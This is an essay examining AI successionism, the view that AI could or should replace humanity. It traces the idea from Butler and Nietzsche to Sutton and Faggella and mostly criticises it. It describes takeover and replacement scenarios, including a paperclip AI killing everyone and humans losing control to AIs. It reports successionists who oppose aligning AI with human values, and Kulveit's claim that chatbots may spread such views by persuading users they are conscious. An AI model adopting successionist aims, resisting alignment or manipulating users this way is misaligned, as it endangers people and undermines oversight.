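# Does the intrinsic value of human life imply that something better could replace us?

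## The argument and the terms it uses

Many people believe that a human life has value in itself, not only because of what the person does for others. Philosophers call this intrinsic value. Some writers argue that anyone who accepts it must also accept that something of greater value could exist, and that humanity may then have reason to let it replace us. The successors they discuss are mostly artificial minds, though biologically altered descendants of humans would also qualify.

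Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. *Alignment and Succession*, a critical essay first published on the blog No Set Gauge, credits the word to the AI researcher Andrew Critch and describes successionists as few but increasingly influential. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also notes that these ideas have gradually gained momentum. Sigal Samuel of Vox, quoted in Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), defines successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction.

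The argument starts from a dilemma. If human life has intrinsic worth, that worth rests on some feature of humans, such as consciousness, reason or the capacity to flourish, and perhaps something else could have that feature to a greater degree. If its worth is not intrinsic, it seems to depend on what humans are useful for, and humans would then keep their place only until something more useful appeared. Lavazza and Vilaça point out in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that humans are currently the only creatures who could stop a large meteorite from destroying all life on Earth. If our value lay only in that ability, we would lose it once there was a good enough automatic defence system.

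A reader commenting on the essay *Alignment and Succession* raised a related dilemma. The reader argued that if you decline to say what determines value and fall back on everyone pursuing their own desires, you can't complain when a powerful AI pursues its desires too. But if you do say what determines value, you have "opened yourself up to replacement of humans being objectively optimal".

### The eight steps

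Ginevra Davis makes the argument briefly in *The Silicon Man*, an essay in Arena on what humanity might be for. She observes that humans are not the smartest, kindest, happiest or most creative creatures possible. If something in our nature makes it good that we exist, something else could, at least in theory, be much better than us. She concludes that humanity is an "intermediary step", a bootloader for greater minds. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

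Several moves are packed into that passage, and others have to join them before anyone arrives at replacement. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Human life has intrinsic value.
2. It has that value because of certain features.
3. Things that are not human could have those features.
4. They could have them to a higher degree than humans do.
5. So something could be more valuable than humans.
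6. We have reason to bring about what is more valuable.
7. Resources are limited, so bringing it about means replacing humans.
8. So replacing humans is acceptable, or even required.

Step 5 is inferred from steps 1 to 4. Steps 6 and 7 are new premises, one about what we have reason to do and one about how much the world can hold. Step 8 is inferred from steps 5 to 7. Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a premise or showing that one of the two inferences fails.

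Step 2 doesn't contradict step 1, because something can be valuable for its own sake and still have that value for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) distinguishes between deriving value from other good things and having value because of some feature. A pleasant experience may be good without deriving its goodness from anything else that is good, but it is still good because it is pleasant. Most philosophers accept that value depends on features in this way, and these features are called the grounds of value. For human beings, Lavazza and Vilaça name sentience, consciousness and rationality.

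Step 3 has its own literature. In *Nonhuman Value*, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) survey theories under which animals, ecosystems, works of art and AI systems might have intrinsic value. They reject what they call ethical anthropocentrism, the view that only humans have intrinsic value.

A parable in *Alignment and Succession* shows how the early steps work together. A person walking in a wood meets a "forest successionist", who asks what is so good about real plants. The walker answers that plants grow, vary, smell nice and rustle in the wind, and that insects live in them. The successionist replies that we can build plastic plants, perhaps with advanced nanotechnology, that have all those properties to a greater degree. *Alignment and Succession* uses the story to make the reasoning look silly, but some readers sided with the successionist. One called the successionist "clearly correct",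 and another described a forest that really would be an improvement, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes.

The later steps need separate support. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can accept Step 6 most easily. On one basic form of consequentialism, an action is right exactly when no alternative open to the agent would have intrinsically better consequences. The research group Forethought claims more broadly in its newsletter that, on standard views, we should choose what is objectively valuable when it conflicts with what we want.

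*Eigenism* (2026), which opposes replacement, explains the reasoning behind step 7. A human life is fragile and prone to suffering, and it takes a lot of resources that could instead support many more digital minds living contented lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, therefore seems to have a reason to use those resources for digital minds.

### Intrinsic, final and instrumental value

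Money has instrumental value, which means it is good because of what it leads to. A banknote that no shop would accept would be worth very little.

The pleasure of a warm bath after a cold walk is a plausible case of intrinsic value. It is good because of what it is like, even if it leads to nothing else. One way to find such cases is to keep asking why something is good. Helping a neighbour in need is good because it is good for people to have what they need, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually we reach something, in this case pleasure, whose goodness we can explain only by saying "it just is". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we have then arrived at intrinsic goodness. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed another test, which is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good.

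Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, whatever that value depends on. A common example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People may treasure it for its own sake but not care about an identical pen from the same workshop, so its value seems to depend on its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguish final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. Much of the older literature treats the two as one, and many writers still use "intrinsic" for both.

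People who call human life "valuable in itself" in everyday talk could mean either of the two, but Step 1 uses the narrower term.

### What "the value of human life" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and each turns the eight steps into a somewhat different argument.

The intrinsic value of a human life can mean the good that the life contains. The philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of candidates includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty, achievement, freedom and adventure. A life can contain more or less of these, and an illness or a happy marriage changes the amount. But what is good for a person need not be good in itself. Good health is good for a villain, for example, yet someone might deny that it makes the world better, and might even think it makes the world worse.

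It can also mean the worth of the being who lives the life, which does not depend on how well that life is going. A patient in constant pain may have few good experiences left, but a doctor still owes that patient the same respect as anyone else. Philosophers call this worth moral status or, following Immanuel Kant, dignity. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake and others can wrong it.

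The value of human life can also mean the value of humanity as a whole. Lavazza and Vilaça ascribe "absolute intrinsic value" to humans in this collective sense, and hold that the universe would be poorer without them. They draw on an argument by the philosopher Guy Kahane, who proposes that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of the domain it belongs to. If nothing beyond the Earth has value, life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe. If humans also matter far more than other sentient creatures, as is commonly believed, then humanity has the greatest cosmic significance of anything. Humanity's collective value need not be the sum of the value of individual humans. Owe and colleagues discuss life, well-being and species under separate headings, since a person might care about the survival of a species as well as the welfare of its members.

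An imaginary case shows how the three differ. Suppose everyone now alive lives to a happy old age and, by free choice, nobody has children. No existing life contains less good than it otherwise would have, and nobody has wronged anybody. Humanity still ends, and if humanity as a whole has a worth of its own, that worth is lost.

Step 4, the claim that non-humans could have the relevant features to a higher degree, also changes with the sense of value. If the value is the good in a life, step 4 means that a successor's life could hold more happiness or knowledge than any human's. If it is the worth of the being, step 4 means that a successor could have a higher standing than a person. If it is the value of humanity as a whole, step 4 means that a successor civilisation could matter more to the universe than ours.

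### How strong a conclusion

People who say that something could be "better than us" may be making a modest claim or a drastic one.

The modest claim, step 5, is that something better is possible. It compares kinds of being without recommending anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, are open to at least the reasoning that leads to it. In *Why Don't You Care About the Values of Any Entities Other Than Humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they judge the future by a standard broad enough to include "weird and wondrous alien civilizations". They expect the outcomes of superintelligence to be horrifying by that standard.

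A stronger claim is that a world containing the better thing would be a better world. This claim belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. Such a world might contain successors alongside humans, or successors in place of humans. *Alignment and Succession* describes the second version of the claim as the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs that have experiences, could be better than the present one or than a more human future.

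The strongest claim is that we ought to let something better replace us. According to Samuel, successionists hold this view and think it wrong to suppress the machines or even to align them with human values. Step 8 has a weaker version, in which letting ourselves be replaced is merely permissible, and a stronger one, in which refusing would be a moral failure.

*Why I Am Not a Successionist*, a forum post, grants much of the argument but rejects this last claim. Its author would prefer a future in which humanity's actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and with fewer "utils", or units of well-being, in total. The author agrees that it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects the idea that a successor could be better "such that we should choose it".

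### Ways of replacing humans

Replacement is an outcome in which successors exist and humans no longer do. It could come about in very different ways.

The most obvious way to replace humans is to kill them. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander retells the standard nightmare scenario, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

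Humans could also dwindle. In Alexander's more cheerful story, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, then the AIs set off to colonise the galaxy, and the humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they preferred robot lovers to real relationships. The reader who posed the dilemma about value imagines an even gentler ending, in which people come to admire a future AI so much that they let it continue as their descendant and have no biological children. *Eigenism* warns that people could also be replaced without choosing it, if they stand by while economic forces gradually erode human influence.

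A third route is voluntary change, in which humans merge with machines, upload their minds to computers or alter their biology until their descendants are no longer human. Torres distinguishes this from AI successionism, arguing that many people in Silicon Valley who reject a takeover by separate AIs do want posthumans to replace our species, as long as they themselves become the posthumans. Alexander doubts that merging will happen by default. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters paired with chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.

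Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force.

Losing control is different from all of these, because humans might go on living, in comfort and in large numbers, while AIs made every important decision. *Alignment and Succession* calls support for that arrangement "control successionism". It uses "experiential successionism" for the view that AIs could take over as the beings whose experiences give the world its moral value, and only this second view includes the possibility of a universe without humans.

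Successors might arrive without replacing anyone, since humans and artificial minds could share the Earth or divide a much larger territory. Forethought suggests a deal in which the region of space around us would be governed according to current human values, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible.

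## Humanity as an intermediate step

Ginevra Davis's picture of humanity as an "intermediary step" now involves computers, but writers have described people as a stage on the way to something greater since at least the nineteenth century. They have disagreed about whether to welcome that prospect.

### From Butler to Minsky

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler observed that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants ever had, and suggested that people were creating their own successors. Humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines might look after them well. The letter is partly a joke, but it ends with a call to destroy every machine. In Butler's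 novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants have destroyed most of theirs. Successionists today make roughly the same forecast as Butler but recommend the opposite response.

The most famous image of humanity as an intermediate step comes from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, published in parts from 1883. The prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man is a rope stretched between the animal and the overman, and that what is great in man is that he is a bridge and not a goal. He adds that people will seem to the overman as apes seem to people. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company and hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity, similarly describes a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents". The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes this line in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

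Nietzsche's overman is someone who creates new values after belief in God has collapsed, not a machine. Nietzsche later mocked the scholars who had taken him for a Darwinist. Zarathustra urges his listeners to *will* that the overman shall be the meaning of the earth. If people have to will a goal, they can't simply have found it in the course of nature, so Nietzsche is a poor authority for the idea that humanity has a cosmic destiny.

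A century later, two founders of AI and robotics described the machines that would succeed us as our children. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years and would take over as our heirs. This prospect did not alarm him much, because he thought of such machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He also imagined that a person could join them by having a robot surgeon replace their brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" (*Scientific American*, 1994), Marvin Minsky answered that they will, but that they will be our children. He added that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of all the creatures that took part in evolution, and that our job is to make sure their work is not wasted.

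Kulveit appeals to the same ancestors and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that countless generations struggled and sacrificed to get us here, and that going extinct would betray them. We can't settle the question by appealing to a debt to them unless we know what they were working for. Most of our human ancestors were presumably working for their children and grandchildren, which supports Kulveit's conclusion, though the fish and early mammals on Minsky's list weren't working for anything.

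### The biological bootloader

When a computer starts, its bootloader copies the core of the operating system into memory, passes control to it, and does nothing until the next restart.

Elon Musk compared people to a boot loader on 3 August 2014, when he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". He added that this was "increasingly probable". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, quoted the post that month alongside another in which Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. So Musk first used the image to express a fear. On 2 April 2025, as Arena records, he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a biological bootloader, this time without the word "hope". He explains the image by saying that silicon circuits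 could not have evolved by themselves, so biology had to come first.

The bootloader comparison is plausible as an account of causes, since a chip factory is unlikely to appear on a lifeless planet. But causing something is different from existing for its sake. A woman's grandparents had to exist for her to be born, but they did not exist in order to produce her, and nobody would think they had served their purpose once she was born. A real bootloader has a purpose because programmers write it to do a job, but nobody designed humans to do a job unless a god made us.

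A defender of the image could reply that natural things have functions without a designer. The heart's function is to pump blood, although no engineer planned it. The philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 paper "Functions" says that a thing has a function when it is there because of what it does. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. Hearts also thump, but they aren't there because they thump, so thumping is not their function. By the same test, building superintelligence is not humanity's function. Humans are here because their ancestors survived and had children, long before anyone could build an AI.

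Even if somebody had made us for a purpose, we would not have to go along with it. In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel imagined us learning that other creatures had bred humans for food, and argued that this discovery would not give our lives meaning. The discovery also would not give us a reason to help with the slaughter.

### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

A different line of thought does without any purpose and holds that succession is coming whatever we want. Its best-known defender is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He set out his case in four steps when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton* (2025):

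1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel told him that he agreed with all four steps and the conclusion.

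Sutton's first and fourth steps are easier to doubt than Patel allowed. Countries with no common government have sometimes agreed to give up a technology. Every member of the United Nations ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was a much easier case, since industry could find substitutes and no country expected to win a war with the chemicals, but it means that Sutton's first step shows only that agreement will be difficult. The fourth step is open to doubt because clever people often work for less clever ones. Sutton has a serious reply, though it relies on a single case. He could say that the differences between people are small and that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide, since chimpanzees now survive largely where humans let them.

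Even if all four steps are right, they concern who holds power and resources, and humans could lose both and go on living. Augmented humans would also satisfy the conclusion. The four steps don't imply that humans will cease to exist, so the argument doesn't support even the prediction that humans will be replaced.

It also leaves open whether succession would be good. Sutton told Patel in the interview that the possibilities include both good and bad outcomes. He has been less guarded elsewhere. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that the creation of superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a February talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) said that we can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. In that case, he said,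 it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton's argument relies heavily on the words "in that case", but inevitability alone is no reason to celebrate. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks we should be proud of it. Inevitability does matter to ethics in one way, because people have no duty to prevent what they cannot prevent, and it may be wise to accept it. But that only excuses inaction. And if embracing AI would change what happens, the outcome is not yet fixed, and Sutton has to show that the change would be for the better.

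Some people in the industry draw a more practical lesson. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. This is a version of the defence "if I don't do it, someone else will". When that is true, refusing would achieve little, but the act can still be wrong, just as burgling an unlocked house is wrong even if someone else would have done it.

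Sutton does have reasons for pride that don't depend on inevitability. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he regards AI as the success of that effort. He also asks Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". From there he sees four great stages, in which dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AIs will be things that someone has designed and therefore understands, and they will design other AIs in turn.

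The claim about understanding is doubtful, since developers train today's neural networks and then have to study them to find out how they work. Patel himself worries in the interview about handing power to entities we don't fully understand. The larger problem is that a new stage isn't necessarily a better one. The first nuclear weapon was also new in the history of the Earth. The phrase "the point of view of the universe" goes back to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who used it to say that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. He was comparing how well things go for different individuals, which a chronological list of stages doesn't do.

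Patel objected that calling AIs part of humanity doesn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks they are "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that both the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton then said that we should want change to be voluntary rather than imposed. This condition is humane, but it fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people must be able to refuse a voluntary change.

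His comparison of AIs with children has a similar problem. In an essay that Slashdot reposted as *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off if it does the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified, but they would also be horrified if a child planned to kill them for the inheritance. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Few defenders of humanity think there is. They usually base human value on traits such as consciousness and reason, so they can object to the killing of eight billion conscious people without caring about DNA.

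### Worthy successors and the direction of evolution

Faggella offers a standard for judging the successor, which Sutton's sequence of stages lacks. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella thinks that if we build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, humanity will probably fade out fairly soon afterwards. He doubts that we'll have much control over this but hopes we can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

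In June 2025 he hosted a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. Kylie Robison covered it for Wired and described an audience of AI researchers, philosophers and technologists. Davis, one of the speakers, doubted that anyone could translate human values into AI. She proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, which means building AI that looks for universal values humans haven't yet discovered.

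Faggella explained the theory behind his standard in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). He takes the terms conatus and potentia from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Conatus is the striving of each thing to go on existing, and Faggella uses potentia for all the powers a thing can bring to that effort. Examples include hard shells, sight, flight, language and consciousness. Life once had none of these, and Faggella supposes that most potentia has yet to appear.

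Faggella gives two arguments for letting potentia grow beyond us. The first is that its growth makes new kinds of good possible. You can value the things you do, such as romantic love, painting or helping your community, only because your ancestors' powers grew until such goals were possible, which they aren't for a sea snail. If the growth of potentia opened up everything we now think worthwhile, further growth should open up more. The second argument is about survival, or what he calls keeping the torch of life alight. An asteroid, a supervolcano, the expanding Sun or a hostile species from elsewhere could end life on Earth, and minds far more powerful than ours would have a better chance of carrying it on. When the interviewer asked whether this meant rushing to build superintelligence, Faggella said it did not. He has in mind what might happen in a thousand years or two million.

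The argument about the good has some force, because it would be surprising if humans were capable of every good there is. But greater powers have also made new evils possible. A sea snail can't fall in love, but it also can't torture anyone or run a death camp. The ability to survive doesn't bring moral value with it either, though the word "subsequently" suggests that it does. An AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips would have enormous potentia. Faggella knows the view can sound cold, and told the Future of Life Institute that he isn't saying only the strong are good. He hopes for successors that are conscious and blissful. In that case, consciousness and bliss make the successors worthy, and potentia is valuable because it leads to those states.

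Spinoza's own philosophy fits awkwardly with the view that humanity is an intermediate step toward something better. In the *Ethics*, he explains the good of each thing by its own striving to persist, and he says that nothing is more useful to a human being than other human beings. On this view, humans have reason to increase human powers, but no obvious reason to make way for something with greater powers.

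Natural selection has no destination, although Sutton's stages and Faggella's potentia both rest on the idea that evolution has been heading somewhere. It preserves whatever helps organisms leave descendants in their environment, and sometimes that means losing abilities. Fish that moved into dark caves have lost their sight, and tapeworms have lost their guts. Today's sea snails have been evolving for as long as we have, and they are not an earlier stage on the way to us. Any species with descendants can look "intermediate", but only in hindsight.

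The futurist John Smart disagrees. According to The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, Smart holds that intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital minds, and that artificial general intelligence will be a transition as large as the first cells or brains. Evolution gives this view some support. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, which suggests that some outcomes are much more likely than others. But being likely doesn't make an outcome a goal, and a process can pass through fixed stages and get worse, just as the human body dependably grows from infancy to maturity and then declines.

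Faggella, in *Martin Rees*, reports the cosmologist's belief that humanity is just a stepping stone from Darwinian life to a new kind of intelligence. The title makes our stepping aside conditional on the new minds being conscious, a condition that Smart's stages don't contain. Someone who accepts it judges the successors by what they are like rather than by their place in the sequence.

### Two different arguments

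In the eight-step argument from intrinsic value, humans are valuable because of certain features, and something else could have more of them. The bootloader argument differs because it bases human value on what humans lead to. That value is instrumental, so it ends once humans have brought about what comes next.

Neither argument implies the other. Suppose a far wiser and happier species lives in another galaxy and never has contact with us. Something better than humans would then exist, but we would not be a step towards it. Now suppose engineers build the paperclip AI. Humanity would then have been a bootloader for something worthless, which is close to what Musk feared in 2014.

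The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If human beings have intrinsic value, they keep it after building a superintelligence. They would stop mattering then only if their only value had been as its builders, and anyone who believes that has rejected step 1.

In her Arena essay, Davis treats the idea that something could be much better than us as if it implied that we are its bootloader. Faggella does something similar when he derives a successor's moral value from its power to survive and to explore new goods. Sutton rarely appeals to the intrinsic value of human life. In BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he claims that part of humans' role in the universe is to create machines that will design new things, which is an entirely instrumental view. The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacement because artificial lives could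 go better than ours, and his argument doesn't require humans to have such a role.

A careful successionist could combine the arguments and say that if a successor would be more valuable than us, and we have reason to bring about what is more valuable, then building it might be the most important thing we ever do. But this reasoning depends on steps 4 to 6, and the comparison with a bootloader gives no further reason to accept them.

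Bakewell, a humanist, objects in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"* to treating present humanity as "something transitional or wrong" instead of dealing with ourselves as we are. A regress argument supports her. If humans matter only because of the minds that come next, those minds may matter only because of the ones after them, and Sutton expects AIs to design further AIs. If every stage got its value only from the next, no stage would ever have any. To stop the regress, some stage has to be valuable in itself, and if one can be, there is no reason to assume that ours is not. The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen made a related complaint about revolutionaries, asking whether they really wanted to condemn living people to hold up a floor for others to dance on some day.

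### Why the view spreads

Kulveit suggests that intelligent people find this reasoning attractive, even if it has these gaps, because it relieves a painful tension. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread a future without value, want to be on the winning side of history, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better. An ideology on which replacement is noble or inevitable eases this tension by letting them see their work as heroic and the future as good.

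In Kulveit's account, nobody has to invent such an ideology deliberately. People recombine ideas already in circulation and repeat the combinations that reduce the discomfort. These ideas include contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the comparison of AIs with children, the charge that putting humans first is bigotry (Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "speciesist"), and stories of unstoppable progress. Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread the ideas too, since a chatbot is more likely to keep people's attention if it persuades them that it is conscious and deserves their care.

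The essay supports these claims with quotations from successionists, but it has no data on who changed their minds or why. It does predict that successionism will appeal most to people who work closest to advanced AI, and that its appeal will grow as that AI approaches, both of which could be tested.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he says that his main argument, about why people believe it, sets its truth aside. He is right to separate these questions, because what causes a belief does not settle whether it is true. A mathematician who wants a theorem to be true because there is a prize for proving it may still produce a correct proof. An account like Kulveit's can weaken one kind of evidence, though. If people in AI companies would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, then the fact that many of them believe it is weak evidence for it.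 Their arguments are unaffected and still need to be answered.

One reader of the essay called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous and that it helps to know how someone becomes one of them. The reply to the first reader concedes that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is", which would mean that such explanations weaken true beliefs about as readily as false ones.

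## Whether intrinsic value can always be exceeded

Steps 2 to 5 of the eight-step argument go from the claim that human life has intrinsic value to the claim that something more valuable is possible. Whether this inference is valid depends on what intrinsic value is, and many philosophers start from G. E. Moore's definition.

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, calls a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, depends only on the thing's own nature. So a thing can't have intrinsic value in one setting and lack it in another, and anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. Moore thinks this would be true even in a universe with different laws of nature. An exact copy of a valuable thing would have the same intrinsic value there, just as a patch exactly like a yellow one would still be yellow.

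By Moore's definition, two things can differ in intrinsic value only if they differ in nature. If a woman has intrinsic value, an atom-for-atom copy of her would have exactly as much, even if a machine assembled it on a distant planet. But Moore didn't claim that every difference in nature changes a thing's value, or that a being with more of some quality is worth more. His definition leaves open whether a being unlike the woman would be worth more, less or the same.

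His test of imagining a thing entirely alone doesn't settle this either. If you imagined a universe containing only one thinking, feeling person and judged it good that she exists, you would learn that she has intrinsic value, but not whether an angel in her place would have more. The test can also mislead, because whatever exists alone is automatically rare. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, points out that rarity passes the test, although she doesn't think rarity is intrinsically valuable.

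### The missing premises

Anyone who wants to get from "humans have intrinsic value" to "something could have more of it" has to add three premises:

- Beings that aren't human could have the features that make humans valuable.
- Those features come in degrees, and value rises with them.
- Humans are not already at the top of the scale.

Let *g* be the amount of the valuable feature that a being has and *V*(*g*) its value. The argument works only if a non-human could have a higher *g* than ours and *V* keeps rising past the human level. If *V* levels off by that point, as it would if everyone above some threshold counted equally, successors could have a much higher *g* than we do without being worth more.

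Ethical anthropocentrists, who find intrinsic value only in humans, reject the premise that other beings could share the relevant features. Owe and colleagues think this view is still common after centuries of criticism. It is incompatible with the belief that a dog's pain is bad in itself.

Its defenders also have to say which feature only humans could have, and Moore's definition makes that difficult. The feature can't be having human parents, because the woman's copy has no parents but must have the same intrinsic value as she does. It could be having a human body and genome, which the copy has. But then a silicon being that reasoned and grieved exactly as the woman does would have no intrinsic value, which is hard to believe. A defender could say that no silicon being could grieve, but that is a claim about which minds are possible, and it wouldn't exclude biologically altered descendants.

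The American philosopher Tom Regan accepted that many animals have value on the same grounds as we do, but he denied that this value comes in degrees. He held that every "subject-of-a-life", roughly a being with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, has equal inherent value. As he explains in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), this includes those who can't reason about moral principles, whom Kant left out. In his 1985 essay of the same name, he argued that if we ranked animals below us because they have less reason or intellect, we would also have to rank some humans below others, which few people are willing to do. On Regan's view, a successor that was a subject-of-a-life would be our equal, however intelligent it was.

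Mary Anne Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, objected that being a subject of a life is a matter of degree. Some creatures have much more self-awareness than others, so it would be odd if value jumped from nothing to full equality somewhere in between. But her objection concerns the bottom of the scale. Value might rise gradually from insects to mammals and still level off at or before humans.

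The remaining premise is that humans don't have the maximum possible value. Immanuel Jakobovits, a former British Chief Rabbi, taught that every human life has infinite value and that even its last few hours do. If he was right, nothing could be worth more than we are in any ordinary sense. But two lives would then be worth no more than one, since infinity plus infinity is still infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for reading Kant's dignity as an infinite amount of intrinsic value. On that reading, our world would be the best of all possible worlds because it contains rational beings, but Kant denied that it is. Infinite value wouldn't give humans any advantage over a successor that also had it.

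Regan's view is the hardest of these to dismiss, because ordinary morality already treats people as equals however much they differ in intelligence or talent.

### Eighty years and eight hundred

The amount of good in a life varies, even if the worth of the person living it doesn't. Suppose we can measure how well a life is going, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it and 5 for a contented one. A human who lives 80 years at level 5 accumulates 400 units of welfare. A successor who lives 800 years at the same level accumulates 4,000.

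At any given moment the successor and the human are doing equally well. The successor simply lasts longer, which doesn't make it ten times as valuable. Suppose two human twins both live at level 5, but one dies at 20 and the other at 80, so their lives contain 100 and 400 units. The early death was terrible because the first twin lost so much, but nobody thinks the other twin was four times as valuable a person. Ten humans who each live for 80 years at level 5 enjoy 4,000 units between them, the same total as the successor, and none of them is a superior being.

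The figures therefore support step 5 only if "value" means the good a life contains. They don't show that the successor has greater worth.

Even the claim about lives depends on adding up welfare, which is questionable. We can say that 4,000 units of welfare is ten times 400 only if welfare has a fixed zero, as mass and length do. Moore also thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. For example, he considered the consciousness of a beautiful object very valuable, although consciousness and the object each have little or no value by themselves. A life might be a whole of this kind. The successor's seventh century might just repeat its sixth, and 80 years with a beginning, a middle and an end might be better than 800 without them. W. D. Ross, another British philosopher, held that any amount of virtue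 is better than any amount of pleasure. If he was right and the units measure pleasure, a short virtuous life could be better than a life with a much larger total.

These doubts count against this particular sum, but a successionist can change the example to a successor that lives for 80 well-shaped years, is as virtuous as the best of us and is at level 6 throughout. Its life would still contain more good than the contented human's.

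Some utilitarians would deny that the worth of the being is a further question. Regan compared people, on this view, to cups of sweet or bitter liquid, where only the liquid has value. The liquid stands for welfare, so exchanging the human for the successor with the 800-year life is like replacing a small cup with a large one, and the world gains 3,600 units.

On the cup picture, however, no being has value of its own, so the successor can't be a more valuable *being*. Anyone who accepts the picture also gives up the belief that a person, rather than the person's experiences, has intrinsic value. Many people have that belief in mind when they accept step 1.

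Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian, replies that the container objection defeats only crude forms of the theory. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* defends "token-pluralistic utilitarianism", which treats each person's welfare as a separate good. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell explains that we should therefore ideally desire each person's well-being separately, for its own sake. While someone who swaps one bag of sugar for another has nothing to regret, a lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers should regret the other's death, even if the survivor goes on to have a longer and happier life.

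Seth Lazar doubts that anyone holds the crude view. In a passage that Chappell (2018) answers in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Lazar argues that total well-being is just the well-being of individuals taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake but each individual's share only as a means. Yet a miser who wants a million pounds but doesn't care about any particular pound seems to have that kind of attitude to money.

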